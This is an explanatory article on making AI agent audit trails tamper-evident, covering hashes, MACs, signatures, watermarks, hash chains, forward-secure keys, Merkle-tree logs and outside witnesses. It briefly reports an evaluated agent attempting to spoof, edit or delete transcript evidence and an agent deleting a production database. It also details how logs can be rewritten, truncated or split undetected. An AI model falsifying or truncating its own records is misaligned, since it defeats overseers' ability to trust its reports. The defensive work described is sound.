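# Fragile and robust marks for AI agent audit trails

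## The records AI agents leave and the two kinds of mark

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to open files, run commands or query databases, using each result to choose the next step. The software around the model, known as the harness, passes these calls to the tools and usually records each one. The result is an audit trail that people can consult later to work out what the agent did. The trail is an ordinary file, so anyone with access to it can change it. Two kinds of mark help with this problem. A fragile mark exposes changes because it stops verifying when the content is altered. A robust mark stays detectable after someone edits, cuts or paraphrases the content, so it still shows where the content came from.

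Suppose a coding agent trying to fix a bug reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, which fail. It edits the file again and submits the result without running the tests again. Some days later, someone changes "failed" to "passed" in the log, so that it records a passing test run that never happened. The edit replaces three letters and leaves the log's length unchanged.

### Three records and their keepers

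The log in that example is an action log, the ordered record of an agent's tool calls, their arguments and their results. Many papers call it a trajectory. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps in a coding agent's trajectory, which include exploring and searching the repository, reading and editing files, running tests and making the final submission. The harness writes this record, and whoever runs the harness stores it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record.

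Most people who later rely on an action log were not there when the agent ran. Some are engineers looking for the step that went wrong. Others have more at stake. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for watermarking agent logs, starts from an operator who faces an audit after an incident and must show which of the logged actions its agent took. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a coding agent that deletes a production database, after which someone must establish which command ran, which safety check evaluated it and whether a human approved it. It also describes a dispute between two organizations in which one's agent delegated a task to the other's. Neither organization has much reason to trust a log kept by the other.

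A chain-of-thought record holds the reasoning a model wrote before it acted or answered. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) treats this reasoning as part of the trajectory, which it defines as a sequence of triples of thought, action and result. With the commercial models of Anthropic and OpenAI, however, the harness never receives the raw reasoning. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* says that it instead receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, with either a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newer models, an empty text field. The customer's software keeps the encrypted copy and returns it unchanged on later turns, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with hidden reasoning, an optional summary and encrypted items for the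 customer to pass back.

So the provider writes this record, the customer often stores it, and only the provider can read all of it. In a personal blog post, *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna reports looking through the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent saves to disk and finding 600 characters of ciphertext where the reasoning should have been. The model uses the record at its next turn. Researchers and investigators consult it to learn why an agent did something, though not all of them think it belongs in an audit trail. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their recorder because reasoning text varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

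An evaluation transcript is the full record of a test run of a model or agent, with its prompts, outputs, actions and scores. The tester's software writes this record. *Log Files*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, describes one such program, Inspect. Inspect writes a log for each task, by default into a folder on the machine of whoever started the test. It also has a function for correcting scores later, which keeps the old value and records the editor's name and reason in the same file. So when a developer tests its own model, the party with the most to gain from a good score holds the transcript.

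Readers of safety evaluations depend on these files even if they only see the final score. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the institute generates thousands of them, and that its staff checked 6,390 for refusals, faults in tool use and other problems that affect what a score means. The agent under test may also have a reason to change the file. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes an incident during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, after which outside investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence.

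### Hash, MAC, signature, watermark

A hash function H takes an input P of any length and returns a short fingerprint of fixed length, the hash H(P). SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes whether a log has one line or a million. Wolfgang and Delp (2001), in *Fragile Watermarking Using the VW2D Watermark*, list the properties that make hashes useful. Computing H(P) from P is easy, but recovering P from H(P) is extremely difficult, as is finding two inputs with the same hash. Changing a single bit of the input changes the output significantly. To check a record, a verifier hashes it again and compares the result with the hash stored earlier. But anyone can compute a hash, so the person who changed "failed" to "passed" can also replace the stored hash with the hash of the new version.

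A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key K. The writer computes a tag t = MAC(K, P), and a verifier with the same key recomputes the tag and compares the two. An intruder without K cannot make a valid tag for the altered log. But anyone who can check a tag can also produce one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *message authentication code (MAC)* therefore states that MACs protect integrity and authenticity but do not provide non-repudiation, the property that stops a writer from later disowning a record.

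A digital signature uses a pair of keys so that anyone can check it without holding a secret. The signer computes s = Sign(private key, P), normally over the hash of P, and a verifier runs Verify(public key, P, s) with the matching public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes the signature as evidence that a recipient can show to a third party. This is a large advantage over a MAC in a dispute between two companies, because the judge needs no secret from either one. The encrypted reasoning that Anthropic returns is in a field named "signature", but outsiders can't check it this way, since customers send the field back for Anthropic's own server to verify.

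Hashes, MACs and signatures sit beside the record. A watermark sits inside it. Lin, Podilchuk and Delp (2001), in *Detection of Image Alterations Using Semi-Fragile Watermarks*, define watermarking as embedding a signal into the original work, in such a way that a viewer does not notice it under normal conditions. In their scheme the marked image is

Y = X + σW

where X is the original image, W is a random-looking pattern that a key generates, and σ sets its strength. The detector regenerates W from the key and measures how strongly the image correlates with it. An action log has no pixels to nudge, so its watermark has to ride on choices the agent makes, for example which of two similar commands it uses to read a file.

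### Marks that must break and marks that must survive

By 2001, researchers on image watermarking were treating robust and fragile marks as separate classes because pictures needed two incompatible kinds of protection. The owner of a photograph wants a mark that can be detected in pirated copies, so it has to survive compression, filtering and deliberate attempts to remove it. A court or an insurer that receives a photograph as evidence wants a mark that does not survive such changes. Wolfgang and Delp wrote that most attacks should easily destroy an authentication mark, and that it is undesirable for the mark to remain in the image afterwards.

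*Secure hybrid robust watermarking resistant against tampering and copy attack* (Deguillaume, Voloshynovskiy and Pun, 2003) explains why an authentication mark needs less strength than a copyright mark. A pirate succeeds by removing a copyright mark, but an image that has lost its authentication mark simply counts as inauthentic. A forger therefore has to put a valid mark on false content. The same argument applies to agent logs only if the verifier knows that the log should have a mark. If a harness seals only some of its runs, a forger can delete the seal and pass the log off as one from an unsealed run.

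A signature over the whole picture would also detect tampering, but Deguillaume and colleagues explain that it cannot show which area changed or how badly, and that it disappears when someone converts the file to another format. Image researchers therefore hid check codes for small areas inside the image. Logs mostly don't have this problem because they are already divided into entries, and a separate hash for each entry is enough to find the one that changed.

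Fragile marks include more than watermarks. Wolfgang and Delp observe that hashing an entire image acts as a fragile watermark, and in that broad sense MACs and signatures are also fragile marks. Robust marks are in practice always watermarks, because a thief who copies only the content leaves behind anything stored beside it.

Lin and colleagues worked on semi-fragile marks, an intermediate type that tolerates a named set of harmless changes and fails on others. Theirs is meant to survive moderate compression of an image and still reveal a region where someone has added or removed a feature. *A Survey of Defenses Against AI-Generated Visual Media* (2024) still sorts authentication methods for synthetic images in much the same way, with robust marks for copyright and semi-fragile ones for detecting and locating forgeries. Zeng and colleagues apply the distinction to coding agents, arguing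 that evidence of ownership should be robust and evidence of tampering fragile, and that a single watermark signal cannot do both jobs well.

### Four questions about one record

People who want to trust a log may want any of four things from it, and a mark that provides one may not provide the other three.

A verifier may want to know whether a record has changed since someone wrote it. Fragile marks are made to check this property, called integrity. Brömme notes that when a log matches a hash from an earlier date, the verifier has evidence that the same sequence of bytes existed by that date. The match does not by itself prove who wrote the log, whether anyone authorized the action, or whether the content is correct.

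Valid hashes don't show that a log is complete, meaning that the harness recorded every event it should have. If the harness had never written down the failing test run, the log would go from the first edit to the second and then to the submission, and every hash in it would verify. (If someone deletes an entry after the harness has written it, hashes that link each entry to the one before can expose the gap.) Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of their recorder, which protects only the events that reach it. Finding an event that the harness never wrote requires a second writer, meaning a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues built one into the sandbox where their agents ran.

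Attribution means identifying which agent, model or owner produced a record. A signature ties a log to a private key, while a MAC ties it only to the group that shares the secret. A robust watermark can link a log to its source even after someone has copied it, trimmed it and removed the signature. *TRACE* and *TrajMark* aim to provide this link. All of these methods identify a key, which is not quite the same as identifying an agent. In Zeng and colleagues' scheme, anyone with the secret key can make a valid mark under any owner's label.

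No mark establishes that what the record states is true. If the harness wrongly wrote "passed", through a bug or by design, the hash, the signature and the watermark on that entry will all still verify. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder can protect entries made before an attacker takes over the machine, but it cannot guarantee that later ones are true. Dai and colleagues call a record "hearsay" when it has only its own writer's word behind it. They distinguish three ways for a record to be wrong, omission, rewriting and fabrication, and one of their examples of rewriting is a failing test recorded as passing.

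If someone rewrites the test result after the harness has hashed the entry, the log has lost its integrity, and a fragile mark can catch the change. But if the harness substitutes the result before hashing, the log is intact but false, and it may be byte-for-byte identical to a true one.

### False alarms and missed changes

Each kind of mark has a typical failure, even when it is used for the question it suits. Lin and colleagues illustrate both failures with a marked image in which someone alters a small feature and then compresses the file. The compression disturbs a fragile mark everywhere, so the detector rejects the entire image, including the parts nobody altered. The detector for a robust mark looks for large-scale correlation, so it treats the small alteration as noise and may miss it.

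The same false alarm can occur in logs. Many harnesses store entries as JSON, a text format in which field order has no meaning. A program that loads such a log and saves it again may reorder the fields, so the hash no longer matches even though the content is the same. The usual remedy is a canonical form, a single agreed byte sequence for each record, so that the same content always has the same hash. This prevents false alarms caused by formatting, but a legitimate redaction would still trigger one.

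A more tolerant check misses more tampering, as Wolfgang and Delp found when they blurred a square region of 256 blocks in a photograph of a tiger. They compared ordinary block hashes with a watermark whose tolerance the user can set. The hashes flagged every altered block. The watermark flagged 255 of them at zero tolerance, 42 at a threshold of 100, 3 at 200 and none at 400, where the doctored image passed as wholly authentic. A second photograph gave a similar decline. However, Wolfgang and Delp also report that the hashes would flag nearly all of an image after even light compression.

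A threshold of this sort responds to the size of a change, which is a poor guide to its importance in a log. Here, changing three letters in a file of several thousand lines reverses the recorded result of the test. The edit also does not weaken the robust mark at all, because that mark is carried by the agent's choices and the word "failed" came from the test program.

A verifier who recomputes the hash of the coding agent's log gets a mismatch, which shows that the log has changed but not whether the change matters. A detector for the robust mark finds it at full strength and attributes the whole log, including the false test result, to the coding agent.

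A mismatch reveals only changes to data that the hash covers. Zeng and colleagues add fragile seals to the agent's trajectory. The seals protect the order of the edits and test runs, their type and the files they concern, but not the text that the tools returned, so an editor could change "failed" to "passed" in the test output without breaking a seal. A secret key doesn't help if the editor is the operator, who holds the key and can mark the altered log again. A checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's size and top hash (one hash that covers every entry) at a given moment, guards against this if someone other than the operator keeps it.

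## Hash chains and evolving keys

A separate hash beside each log entry shows which entry changed but does not expose deletions, because someone can remove a failing test run together with its hash and leave no mismatch. A hash chain addresses this by using each entry's hash to compute the next entry's hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta, who used it for time-stamping.

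### Building and checking a chain

To append an entry, the harness first writes it in canonical form. It then combines those bytes with the entry's sequence number and the previous entry's hash, hashes the combination, and stores the result beside the entry:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), i, e_i)

Here e_i stands for the canonical bytes of entry i, and h_0 is a fixed starting value, such as all zeros. To produce canonical bytes, *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a gateway that authorizes agents' tool calls, sorts the fields of a JSON message and removes the whitespace before computing a tag. Bindschaedler and colleagues use CBOR, a binary format, instead of JSON because programs differ in how they write decimals and Unicode characters in JSON.

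The three inputs also need clear boundaries. If the harness joined the number and the text directly, entry 1 with the text "2 files read" and entry 12 with the text " files read" would produce the same bytes. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), which chains the log of an agent that works in a loop, prevents this with an encoding that gives each combination of number, entry and previous hash a different hash input.

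The coding agent's log has five entries. To check entry i, a verifier recomputes h_i from the stored h_(i−1) and e_i, then compares the result with the stored h_i. The table gives the outcome of each check after someone changes the test result in entry 3 and then tries to repair the chain.

| Entry | Change e_3 only | Also replace h_3 | Also replace h_4 and h_5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the file | passes | passes | passes |
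| 2. Edit the file | passes | passes | passes |
| 3. Run the tests | **fails** | passes | passes |
| 4. Edit the file again | passes | **fails** | passes |
| 5. Submit | passes | passes | passes |

After an edit to entry 3, replacing h_3 moves the mismatch to entry 4, because the harness computed h_4 from the old h_3. Replacing h_4 moves it to entry 5, and replacing h_5, the last hash, removes it. A verifier who had written down the original h_5 would still notice the edit, since a change to any entry changes every hash after it. If someone deletes entry 3 instead of editing it, the check on entry 4 fails and the numbering jumps from 2 to 4.

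### Rewriting the chain and cutting off its end

The last column of the table shows the main weakness of a plain chain. Recomputing hashes requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can change a record and recompute every hash from that point on. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format for agents, gives times of about 0.1 milliseconds per record for the canonical form and 0.01 for the hash. At that rate, rebuilding a log of 10,000 entries takes about a second.

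Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) acknowledge that the hash chain in *BioFirewall*, their software for screening genome-editing plans, cannot detect a rewrite by the administrator, who controls both the log and its verifier. The chain does detect accidental corruption and tampering by people without privileges. Kodathala likewise acknowledges that a rewrite of the gateway's whole audit database can be detected only if someone keeps the latest hash elsewhere.

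Cutting off the end of the log is easier still, because h_1 and h_2 don't depend on later entries. Someone who deletes entries 3, 4 and 5 has nothing to recompute, and the remaining entries form a valid log of a run in which the agent read a file, edited it and stopped. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues point out that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a verifier cannot tell a truncated log from one that was always short. Their verifier can therefore check the log against an entry count and latest hash kept outside it.

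Bindschaedler and colleagues measured these gaps on a log of 10,000 events. They edited, deleted or swapped events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its very end. A plain chain exposed every swap, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last event because each event in their design stores only its predecessor's hash, so no event stores the hash of the last one. An attacker who edits or deletes the last event therefore always succeeds, and the 90% detection rate depends on which positions were tested. They also tested forks, in which a second recorder builds a different continuation from the same beginning. Both branches are valid chains, and the plain chain exposed none of the ten forks.

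### A key that changes after every entry

The harness can stop outsiders from rebuilding the chain by replacing the plain hash with a MAC under a secret key K, so that h_i = MAC(K, h_(i−1), i, e_i). *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests such a log against five kinds of tampering, with 100 trials of each. These include deleting an entry, swapping two entries, and forging one entry's tag and copying it into the next entry so that the link looks intact. The verifier detected the tampering in all 500 trials, as the definition of a MAC predicts when attackers don't have the key. The trials did not include cutting off the end of the log, which an attacker can do without the key.

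But the harness needs K every time it writes an entry, so K normally sits on the same machine as the log. An intruder who takes over that machine gets both and can rewrite the log from its first entry.

In the late 1990s, the cryptographers Bellare and Yee, and then Schneier and Kelsey, worked out a remedy in which the MAC key is replaced as the log grows and each old key is destroyed. An intruder who breaks in today then cannot alter yesterday's entries. Cryptographers call this property forward security, and Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* credits Bellare and Yee with defining it first. Bellare and Yee also numbered the entries, while Schneier and Kelsey linked them in a hash chain.

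Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, have in mind a device such as an electronic wallet, which someone may break into, and a trusted computer at a bank, which the wallet contacts now and then. The two share a secret starting key, A_1. For each entry j, the device computes

Y_j = H(Y_(j−1), e_j)

Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j)

A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

The logging machine stores the chain value Y_j and the tag Z_j with the entry, then overwrites A_j with A_(j+1). Nobody can run H backwards, so an intruder who finds A_(j+1) cannot recover A_j. The trusted computer still has A_1 and can compute every later key in turn to check the tags. The full scheme, published in a journal as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), also encrypts each entry with a key derived from A_j. An intruder therefore cannot read the old entries, and the trusted computer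 can let an auditor read selected ones without enabling the auditor to forge them.

If an intruder takes over the coding agent's machine just after entry 5, the only key there is A_6. Putting a false test result in entry 3 would change Y_3, Y_4 and Y_5, and valid tags for those values require A_3, A_4 and A_5, which the harness has erased. If the intruder arrives days later, after the run has ended, there may be no key to steal, because this scheme closes a log by writing a final record and erasing the last key.

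The protection depends on the old keys being erased. Dörre and Ottenhues warn in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* that secure erasure is hard to achieve and a research topic of its own. The protection also depends on who has seen A_1. An operator who copies that key when the run starts can regenerate all the others and rewrite the whole log, so evolving keys protect a log only against people who get in later.

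### What stays exposed after a break-in

Entries written after the break-in have no protection, because the intruder holds the current key and can derive every later one. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that the machine will then log whatever the attacker wants, and that cryptography cannot prevent anyone from deleting entries, only make the deletion visible afterwards. They also say that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to the trusted computer should send each entry there immediately, which makes the scheme unnecessary. Many agents call a model over the network at every step, so their harnesses often have that option.

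Researchers disagree about whether the scheme detects truncation. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted computer to notice missing entries the next time the two machines made contact. Ma and Tsudik object that it cannot do so if the entries never left the device and it does not know how many there should be. An intruder has good reason to delete the last entries before a break-in, because they are the most likely to record it. The evolving key restricts this attack. An intruder who cuts off entries 4 and 5 cannot write a new entry 4, since A_4 no longer exists, so the log has to end at entry 3 without a closing record, but a crash can leave a log in the same state.

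Ma and Tsudik also found a problem with the scheme's shortcut for auditors. An auditor can check the links between the Y values and then ask the trusted computer to check only the last tag, because a valid tag on the last link is supposed to cover everything before it. But an intruder with A_6 can change entry 3, recompute Y_3 to Y_5, and add an entry 6 with a valid tag. The old tags on entries 3, 4 and 5 no longer match, but the auditor doesn't check them. The trusted computer detects the change only when it receives the log and tests every tag.

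Their own design folds each new tag into a single running tag for the whole log, then erases the new tag. To cut off entries 4 and 5, an intruder would have to remove their contribution from the running tag, which is infeasible without the erased tags.

Journald, the logging system that almost all modern Linux distributions install by default, has offered evolving keys since 2012. Dörre and Ottenhues explain in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* that journald changes the key at fixed intervals, 15 minutes in their example, rather than after each entry. An intruder can therefore also forge or remove entries logged earlier in the same interval.

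They also found two more serious flaws, neither of which involved breaking a MAC. The verification tool did not check whether a key was too recent for the entries it sealed, so an intruder could invent entries for any past date and seal them with a current key. The tool also did not check that the sealed intervals followed one another without a gap, so an intruder could truncate the log. Both flaws had been there from the start and lasted more than a decade, until the developers fixed them in version 255 of systemd, the package that contains journald. The Linux vendor SUSE rates the truncation flaw as low in severity and notes that the developers reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. An agent log built on a sound scheme could fail in the same way if its verifier leaves out a check.

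### Who can check a MAC and who can check a signature

Even with evolving keys, a MAC has its main drawback, which is that anyone given A_1 to check the log could also rewrite all of it. Schneier and Kelsey therefore have their auditor send the last tag to the trusted computer and wait for an answer. Ma and Tsudik consider this a weakness because the computer must be available for every check and is a single point of failure. They describe a later scheme by Holt that uses public-key signatures instead, so verifiers don't need the trusted computer. Signing keys can evolve as MAC keys do, with the signer erasing each old private key.

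| Mark on each entry | Who can check it | Who can rewrite old entries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Anyone | Anyone who can write to the file |
| MAC, fixed key | Key holders | Key holders, and an intruder who finds the key |
| MAC, evolving key | Holders of the starting key | Holders of the starting key |
| Signature, fixed key | Anyone with the public key | The signer, and an intruder who finds the private key |
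| Signature, evolving key | Anyone with the public key | Only someone who kept the old private keys |

None of these marks prevents truncation if each covers only its own entry. Ma and Tsudik note that Holt's scheme is still vulnerable to truncation, and they use a running tag in their own design to prevent it.

The time and storage that signatures require used to count against them, but matter little for agents. Sharif estimates that signing a record takes one to two milliseconds, which is over a hundred times as long as computing a hash but far less than a call to a language model. Ma and Tsudik considered 64 bytes of hash and MAC per entry too much for sensors and medical implants, but a typical agent record in Sharif's format already takes 500 to 800 bytes. The choice between a MAC and a signature can therefore depend on who needs to check the log. A MAC is enough for a company that only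 wants to detect intruders tampering with its own records, but outsiders need a signature to check them.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif's format combines these parts in a log made for agents. Version 01, dated 19 August 2026, is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not a standard. Sharif, who works at the company CyberSecAI, hopes to get it onto the standards track, but the IETF's page for the first version, from March, lists no publication stream and no standing as a future standard. Version 01 expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* is another Internet-Draft on auditing agents.

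Each record is a JSON object with twelve mandatory fields. Most of them describe the event: the agent and its version, the session, the time, the type of action, its details and its outcome. One field states whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Two fields point back to the previous record, by its identifier and by its hash:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

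JCS (the JSON Canonicalization Scheme) is a published canonical form for JSON, and "hex" encodes the hash as 64 hexadecimal characters. A record may also carry a signature, made with the agent's private key, over all its other fields.

For privacy, the records contain hashes of a tool's inputs and outputs instead of the text. In the coding agent's case, the test output, including the word "failed", would be in a separate store, and the trail would hold only the output's hash. If someone changed the word in that store, the output would no longer match the hash. If the store lost the output, the trail could still show that the agent had received a response from the test program, but not what the response was.

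The draft allows truncation to go undetected. Its records have no sequence numbers, and it only recommends the closing record, which holds a record count and a hash over the whole session. In Sharif's example, a payment agent opens a session, screens the recipient against a sanctions list, approves a transfer of £500, makes the transfer and closes the session, all in six records. If someone deletes the last two, the remaining four pass every step of the draft's verification procedure and describe a payment that the agent approved but never made. Signatures would not reveal the deletion, because those on the first four records stay valid. The draft also advises monitoring systems to add a substitute closing record, marked as crash recovery, to any session that lacks one, which could give a truncated session a regular ending.

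Even when a closing record exists, the verification procedure has no step for comparing that record's count or session hash with the other records. This resembles the omission in journald, where the file contained the data needed to expose tampering but the tool did not use it.

An attacker can also still rewrite an entire unsigned trail. Sharif acknowledges that an injected record breaks the chain only if the attacker cannot modify all the records after it. Signatures would prevent this, but they are optional, and under the draft's procedure the verifier checks them "if signatures are present". An attacker could therefore remove them all, rewrite the chain and present the result as an unsigned trail, unless the verifier knows that this agent always signs. The draft also has no evolving keys, so an intruder who steals the agent's private key can re-sign the agent's old records as well as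 the new ones.

As the main safeguard against such an intruder, Sharif recommends keeping the session hash in a separate, append-only system. If another party runs that system, a session rewritten later will not match the stored hash. But the session hash is part of the closing record, so if someone cuts a session short before it closes, there is no stored hash to compare.

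## Merkle-tree logs and outside witnesses

A hash held by another party exposes a rewritten log, but checking a single entry of a hash chain against it is slow. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the history behind the stored hash, the operator has to produce every later entry so the verifier can recompute the chain to its end. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that this could take 800 megabytes for a random entry in a log of 80 million. Their design, which uses a Merkle tree to combine hashes in pairs instead of one after another, proved the same thing with 3 kilobytes.

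### A tree over eight entries

Suppose the coding agent's log ended yesterday with its five entries. Today the agent runs the tests, edits the file and submits again, which brings the log to eight. The harness hashes each entry to make a leaf, hashes neighboring leaves together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root:

```
                    root
                /          \
          n1234              n5678
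         /     \            /     \
      n12       n34      n56       n78
     /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
    n1   n2   n3   n4  n5   n6   n7   n8
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs, requires a 0 byte in front of each log entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before they are hashed. This stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a log entry.

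An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. To check entry 3, the failed test run, a verifier who has the root needs only three hashes from the operator: n4, n12 and n5678. The verifier computes

n3 = H(0, e3)

n34 = H(1, n3, n4)

n1234 = H(1, n12, n34)

root = H(1, n1234, n5678)

and compares the result with the root. If someone has changed "failed" to "passed", n3 comes out different, and so does every hash above it. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. Eight entries need 3 hashes, or 96 bytes with SHA-256, and a million entries need about 20, or 640 bytes.

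A consistency proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's. The specification splits a tree at the largest power of two below the number of entries, so yesterday's tree had the first four entries on the left and the fifth alone on the right. Its root was H(1, n1234, n5). The operator supplies n1234, n5, n6 and n78. The verifier checks that the first two give yesterday's root, then computes n56, n5678 and today's root from the same four hashes. If both roots match, the first five entries are the same in both logs, because an operator who had altered or deleted one of them couldn't find hashes that produce both roots. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

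An operator who rewrites entry 3 can rebuild the tree as easily as a plain hash chain, so to detect the change, the verifier needs a root from a checkpoint made before the rewrite.

### From an untrusted logger to Certificate Transparency

Schemes with evolving keys assume that the logging machine is honest until someone breaks into it. Crosby and Wallach assumed that the logger might cheat from the start. In their design, the logger signs a new root each time it adds an event. The clients that submitted the events immediately pass these signed roots to auditors, who demand inclusion and consistency proofs from the logger. At least one auditor must be honest. The auditors must also check the events, because the logger can alter an event without risk if it is predictable that nobody will check it. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core.

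The largest use of such trees is on the web. A browser accepts a website's identity because a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate linking the site's name to its public key. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked may issue a certificate for the site to an impostor. Certificate Transparency, which a team led by Google introduced in 2013, exposes such certificates by having authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs. Its first specification was RFC 6962. Laurie and colleagues wrote the replacement, RFC 9162, and describe its tree as essentially Crosby and Wallach's with a different treatment of incomplete trees. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, knows of no implementation that uses the newer version.

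When an authority submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, typically 24 hours. The operator also regularly signs a statement of the tree's size and root, known in Certificate Transparency as a signed tree head. This statement serves as a checkpoint once someone else keeps a copy. Monitors download the entries, recompute the root and alert website owners to certificates they did not request.

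Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject those without receipts. Chrome's policy requires receipts from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and from three for a longer one, and the logs must have at least two different operators. Nothing similar forces an agent's harness to log every tool call unless the tools refuse calls without a receipt.

Agent logs also can't reveal as much as certificate logs. Even with certificates, some DigiCert customers asked the certificate authority to keep private domain names out of the logs, until it began logging all new public certificates in June 2026. An agent's operator would probably submit only hashes, since tool results can contain customer data. Outsiders could then check that the log only grows, but could not spot a suspicious entry the way a website owner can spot a certificate they didn't request.

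### How operators run the logs and monitors check them

Older certificate logs answer queries from a database, while newer ones publish the tree as flat files that anyone can download and ordinary web caches can serve. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) describes a year of running three of the newer logs at Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority. One server handled all the writing for each log, and the software's developer estimated that a similar log would cost about $10,000 a year to run. These logs add a certificate before they issue the receipt, so a receipt never refers to an entry that is still waiting to be added. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs by the end of February 2026. Most other authorities still relied mainly on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo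 that spring, according to a mailing-list post titled *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*.

Chrome's security engineers run a monitor that checks whether each log is reachable, includes the certificates it should and remains consistent. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) names eight log operators and gives a 24-hour target for responding to incidents. Independent monitors also matter. In July 2025, files were missing from one of Cloudflare's new logs. Cloudflare's own monitor recorded this but raised no alert, as Valenta (2025) acknowledged in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* when thanking a correspondent who had also noticed.

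An outside monitor, Cert Spotter, also exposed a fault in a log called Yeti 2022. Ayer, who developed the monitor, describes the fault in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root that did not match the one the operator had signed for that size. Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, then flipped each bit of that entry's hash in turn and found that the tree contained a version of the hash with one wrong bit, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

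The operator could not repair the log. It could not feasibly find a certificate that matched the wrong hash, and correcting the tree would have contradicted a root it had already signed. The log became read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. Websites kept working because their certificates also had receipts from other logs. The monitor would have raised the same alert if someone had altered the entry on purpose, so a mismatch alone does not distinguish tampering from an accident. An agent's operator who keeps only one log should expect the same ambiguity, with no second log to fall back on.

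### Split views and the witnesses who expose them

A dishonest operator can pass every check described so far by keeping two logs, which is called a split-view attack. Suppose the coding agent's operator shows an auditor a log in which the test failed and shows a customer one in which it passed. The operator builds a tree for each version, signs both roots and extends both trees as the agent works. The auditor and the customer each receive valid inclusion proofs, and each new root is consistent with the last one they saw. Neither sees a problem until they compare checkpoints and find two different roots for the same tree size, both signed by the operator.

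Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can evade their auditing in this way and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They mention "gossip", in which readers exchange tree heads, but leave it undefined. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025, including four logs that accidentally published inconsistent tree heads. One failed because an operator reused its signing key for a test log. Two more failed when an operator connected a test log to the production storage, and the fourth failed after a botched database recovery.

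Treitz used an automated prover to work out whom the participants can correctly blame when a browser accepts a false certificate. If the logs and the monitor are honest, Certificate Transparency identifies the responsible authority. A dishonest log can prevent this by hiding the entry from the monitor. If browsers pass tree heads to the monitor, the monitor can detect the log's dishonesty, but it still can't blame the authority because a tree head doesn't contain the certificate. Similarly, two readers of the agent's log could use their checkpoints to prove that the operator kept two histories, but they would need the entries themselves to discover that the histories differed in the test result.

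Chrome has an optional check in which some users' browsers send Google a random sample of the receipts and certificates they encounter, and Google looks for them in the logs. If the browsers report each false certificate with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of n is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% sample, an attacker who uses 100 false certificates has a 63% chance of being caught, but one who uses a single certificate has only a 1% chance. Sampling is therefore a poor defense for an agent log when an attacker needs to change only one entry, such as a failed test.

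Witnesses, outside parties that each store the latest checkpoint they have signed for a log, make the comparison routine. For each new checkpoint, the operator sends the witness the size, the root and a consistency proof from the previous checkpoint. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new checkpoint and stores it in place of the old one. It refuses to sign a different root for the same size, or any tree that does not extend the one it has stored. If the operator asks it to sign both versions of the agent's log, the witness has two contradictory statements signed by the operator and can publish them.

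Readers then accept only checkpoints that enough witnesses have signed. With five witnesses and three required signatures, any two groups of signers share at least one witness, so the operator can get two conflicting checkpoints accepted only if at least one witness breaks the rules. If four signatures are required, at least three witnesses would have to break the rules, but two witnesses going offline can block new checkpoints.

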